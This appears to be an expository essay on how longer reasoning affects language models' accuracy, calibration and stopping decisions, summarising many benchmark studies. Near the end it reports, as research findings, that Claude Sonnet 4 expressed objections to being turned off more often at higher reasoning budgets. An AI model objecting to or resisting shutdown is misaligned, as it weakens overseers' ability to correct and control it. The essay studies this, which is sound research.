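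Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer helps only if each answer is likely enough to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent answers is then right about 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

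These methods all work quite differently from a logical inductor's daily updates. From one day to the next, traders that have lost money lose influence over LIA's prices. A language model does most of its learning in training, and while it answers a question, usually only the text in its context changes. It has no market that reduces the influence of lines of reasoning that failed on earlier questions. Nobody has proved that a model's answers approach the truth as it reasons for longer, so the evidence has to come from tests. One advantage a model has over LIA is that it works on the question someone asked, while LIA works on whatever its traders trade.

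### Where accuracy levels off

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares models at reasoning settings from none to xhigh (extra high). The table shows the percentage of correct answers in four sets of results.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, first set | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, second set | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
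| Claude Sonnet 5, first set | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, second set | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

In its first set, GPT-5.6-luna gained 50 points from a little reasoning and only 2 from the last increase in reasoning, when it was already getting most questions right. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with a little reasoning than with none, but the difference is within the margin of error.

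Strong models also gain little on easy tasks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the weak GPT-5 Nano improved from 77.0% to 84.3%, while GPT-5.5 improved only from 95.0% to 95.6%. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), raising GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low reasoning increased its score on a measure of agreement from 0.701 to 0.760, and higher settings added little.

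Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. *WybeCoder* (2026) has models write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. Their success rate kept rising, with no sign of levelling off, as compute increased by several orders of magnitude. For a system that splits a problem into parts, using all the model calls on one attempt worked better than dividing them between two, up to a total of 1,200 calls. For a simpler system, one attempt was better only up to 22 calls.

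Extra samples can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 18 of 22 hard problems with repeated sampling and got 10 of 78 easy ones wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 of the hard problems but got 18 of the easy ones wrong, for a net loss of four, which is not statistically significant.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test with much larger budgets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested five models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

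Epoch AI ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000. The original run cost roughly $20,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. Every successful attempt at those three problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut it off.

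The successful attempts together cost at most about $5,400. Almost all the money went on attempts that produced no solution, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. Even for a problem that Astra solved every time, the cost ranged from $47 to $271. An agent that had known in advance which problems Astra would solve could have saved most of the money. The extra attempts changed the budget, the setup and the number of tries at once, so they don't show how success grows with any one of them.

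A model's failure to solve a problem doesn't show that the problem is out of reach. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of its 68 problems, many of them from an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning makes models less accurate on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that name two items, such as an apple and an orange, then include up to five irrelevant mathematical statements before asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. As the researchers raised the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. The longer reasoning tended to include repeated attempts to use the irrelevant statements. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

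In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but with more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included 16 students with their actual grades, the predictions stayed closely tied to study hours. The extra reasoning seems to have done the most harm when the model had no actual grades to check its ideas against.

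Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements in the question, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that reasoning caused the errors, because a model that makes an early mistake may write more as a result. Tests in which the researchers set the reasoning budget avoid this problem, but their results were mixed. For example, o3 became more accurate with more reasoning when the distractions were computer code. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed highly accurate however long they reasoned.

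Newer models show smaller declines on other tasks. In the test of word meanings, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 92.2% at low effort to 91.8% at xhigh, and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% at low to 92.9% at high. But that test wasn't designed to distract models, so the results don't show whether newer models would still miscount the fruit.

Some reports of declining accuracy arise because researchers plot accuracy only among the attempts still unfinished at each length of reasoning. Suppose a model is working on four problems and currently has the right answer to three. It then finishes two of those three, leaving one right answer and one wrong. Accuracy among the unfinished attempts has dropped from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

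Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured this effect on competition mathematics problems in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The attempts still running had improved by 8.5 points, so the drop came entirely from correct attempts finishing early, which lowered the average by 16.8 points. They found the same explanation wherever accuracy fell in their tests of six models. It doesn't explain the falls that Gema and colleagues found when they set the budget, because those figures include every question at each budget.

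### Does confidence become more accurate?

An agent deciding whether to act on an answer also needs to know how likely the answer is to be right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that reason less, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

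The reasoning models were better calibrated, and not just because they answered more questions correctly. On a set of trivia questions, one pair of models had similar accuracy (71.8% and 72.7%), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.9 points for the ordinary model and 4.2 points for the reasoning model. When Yoon and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different stages, they found that calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on.

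The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. When the researchers removed the passages in which the model considered alternatives or rechecked its steps, its gap rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points. Making models reason longer by adding the word "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration.

Later tests also suggest that the benefit has limits. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures the average squared error of stated probabilities, so lower scores are better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models forecast quantities by giving ranges, and more effort generally made the ranges better calibrated. But the ranges from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were still too narrow at every confidence level tested.

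Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took statements from climate reports, hid the experts' confidence ratings and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its thinking budget increased, meaning that it overestimated the experts' ratings. This is a warning for anyone who asks a model how settled a scientific claim is. But both results could be right, because this study tested the model's estimates of other people's confidence, while Yoon and colleagues tested confidence in the model's own answers.

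*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) claims, based on 47 trick questions and a small Llama model, that calibration first improves and then worsens with longer reasoning. Its figures don't support this, because calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning budget, which is impossible with a calibration error of 0.015.

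### Predictable changes of mind

In the long run, a logical inductor expects no net change in its prices as it computes. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a similar property in six language models. A martingale is a sequence of values in which the expected next value always equals the present one. The questions included forecasts of events, debatable opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about which papers a conference should accept. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each stage on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line to the results:

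change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

If the Martingale Score, M, is 0.1, a claim that starts at 90% is expected to gain 8 percentage points more in one step than a claim that starts at 10%. If beliefs change only in unpredictable directions, M should be about zero.

M was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for single steps, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. A trader in a market could profit from this pattern by buying claims that the model already favoured and selling them a step later. A logical inductor's prices would have to adjust in response, but nothing forces a language model to correct the pattern while it reasons.

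The pattern was also associated with bad forecasts. When a model's score was around 0.04, its forecasts tended to be worse than giving every event a 50% chance.

Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the result, because a first rating that is too high by chance makes the following change look too low, which makes M smaller. A more serious problem is that the ratings measure what the text expresses, which may differ from the model's underlying probability. A model that leaned towards a claim from the start but made its case gradually would get a positive score even if that probability never moved. The test also differs from the theorem about logical inductors, which concerns the inductor's own expectation of its later price rather than a pattern that an observer finds across many questions. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer current.

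Confidence can rise without bias. Suppose a reasoner gives two answers 50% each and knows that further thought will raise one of them to 90%, and that each is equally likely to rise. On average, she expects each answer's probability to stay at 50%. But the probability of the answer she finally chooses will always have risen from 50% to 90%.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) takes a model that answers questions about images and traces back the probability it gave to its eventual answer. That probability unsurprisingly rose as the model approached its answer, but it rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so the rise gave little indication of which answers to trust.

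*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two estimates that allow a fairer test. Before reasoning, a model can estimate the chance that it will answer correctly, and afterwards it can estimate the chance that the answer it gave is correct. If its first estimate is 60% on many questions, its later estimates for those questions should also average 60%.

### Knowing when to stop

Even a perfectly accurate forecast of how a model will do isn't enough to decide when it should stop. Zhou and colleagues compare the probability that the answer the model would give now is right with the probability that its final answer will be right. The value of continuing is then

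chance that the final answer is right − chance that the current answer is right − cost of continuing

where a right answer is worth 1. Suppose two attempts each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right, stopping adds 25 points in one case and loses 25 in the other. The forecast for the final answer is 50% in both cases, and if it is accurate, it has no predictable drift in either. So a model could pass a test for predictable drift and still reason for too long.

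Good's theorem doesn't rule out that thinking longer can make a language model's answers worse, even ignoring the time and compute it takes. The theorem assumes that an agent makes the best use of its later beliefs, but a language model can find the right answer and then give a different one.

To see how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues restarted the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning four times from each of 379 places where it already had a correct answer. Continuing reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The model kept the correct answer all four times in 348 of the 379 cases, so the loss came from the other 31. Continuing could not improve accuracy in this test because every starting answer was already right. It can only help when the starting answer is wrong, but the decision to continue has to be made without knowing whether the answer is right.

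A program with access to the right answers that stopped every attempt at the best moment would have raised this model's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% and used 39% fewer tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy would have risen from 77.5% to 80.0%. No stopping rule that didn't need the answers both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

One such rule stops when successive answers agree. It cut the smaller model's average use from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but reduced accuracy to 65.5%. At $6 per million tokens, the output price listed on Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* page for that model, the rule would save about 0.7 cents per question. It would therefore be worth using only if a correct answer were worth less than about 6 cents.

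The model's current answer can also be a bad guide to the answer it would give after more reasoning. At 90 of the selected points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false statement that the model had made a mistake and that the correct answer was different. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the false statement.

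Models can also stop too early. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) lets models gather evidence about an image before they answer. After one piece of evidence, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was already more than 70% confident in 46% of cases, compared with 13% for a much larger model. It was also more confident in its wrong answers (93%) than in its right ones (89%). This test involves new observations as well as thinking, but the same misplaced confidence could make a model stop reasoning too soon.

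### Who decides how long a model reasons

These results support part of the argument for waiting. On many tasks, a model's answers are better on average after longer reasoning, and its confidence is often more accurate. But the gains depend on the model and the task, and on some tasks longer reasoning makes the results worse. An agent therefore needs evidence from similar questions before it assumes that thinking longer will improve its beliefs.

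The results are much weaker evidence about whether a model would choose to think for longer. In the tests of reasoning effort, a researcher chose the setting. In Epoch AI's test, Astra could check how much time and money it had left, but the program running it continued until Astra solved the problem or reached a limit. An attempt that used the full $300 would not show that Astra considered another dollar of computing worthwhile.

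Developers' training choices affect how long a model reasons, even when it stops by itself. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. When the researchers added a penalty for overthinking to its training, its best accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning was shorter because of the penalty they chose, and a different penalty could have produced a model that reasoned for longer, whether or not the extra reasoning was useful.

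A model's stated preferences can also change with its reasoning budget, so it would not be enough to ask the model whether it wants more time. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 questions about being turned off, the share of answers that expressed no objection fell from 60% to 47% as the budget increased, while for o3 it rose from 72% to 76%.

A better test would deduct some of the model's reward for thinking and vary how useful the thinking is. In the 15-cent bet on a digit of π, for example, a 5-cent calculation is worth buying if it finds the digit, but not if it shows only whether the digit is a 9. The model should also stop paying for the digit if the price rises above 8.5 cents. Correct choices in unfamiliar situations, where the model couldn't rely on a habit from training, would be good evidence that it can judge when thinking is worth the lost reward.
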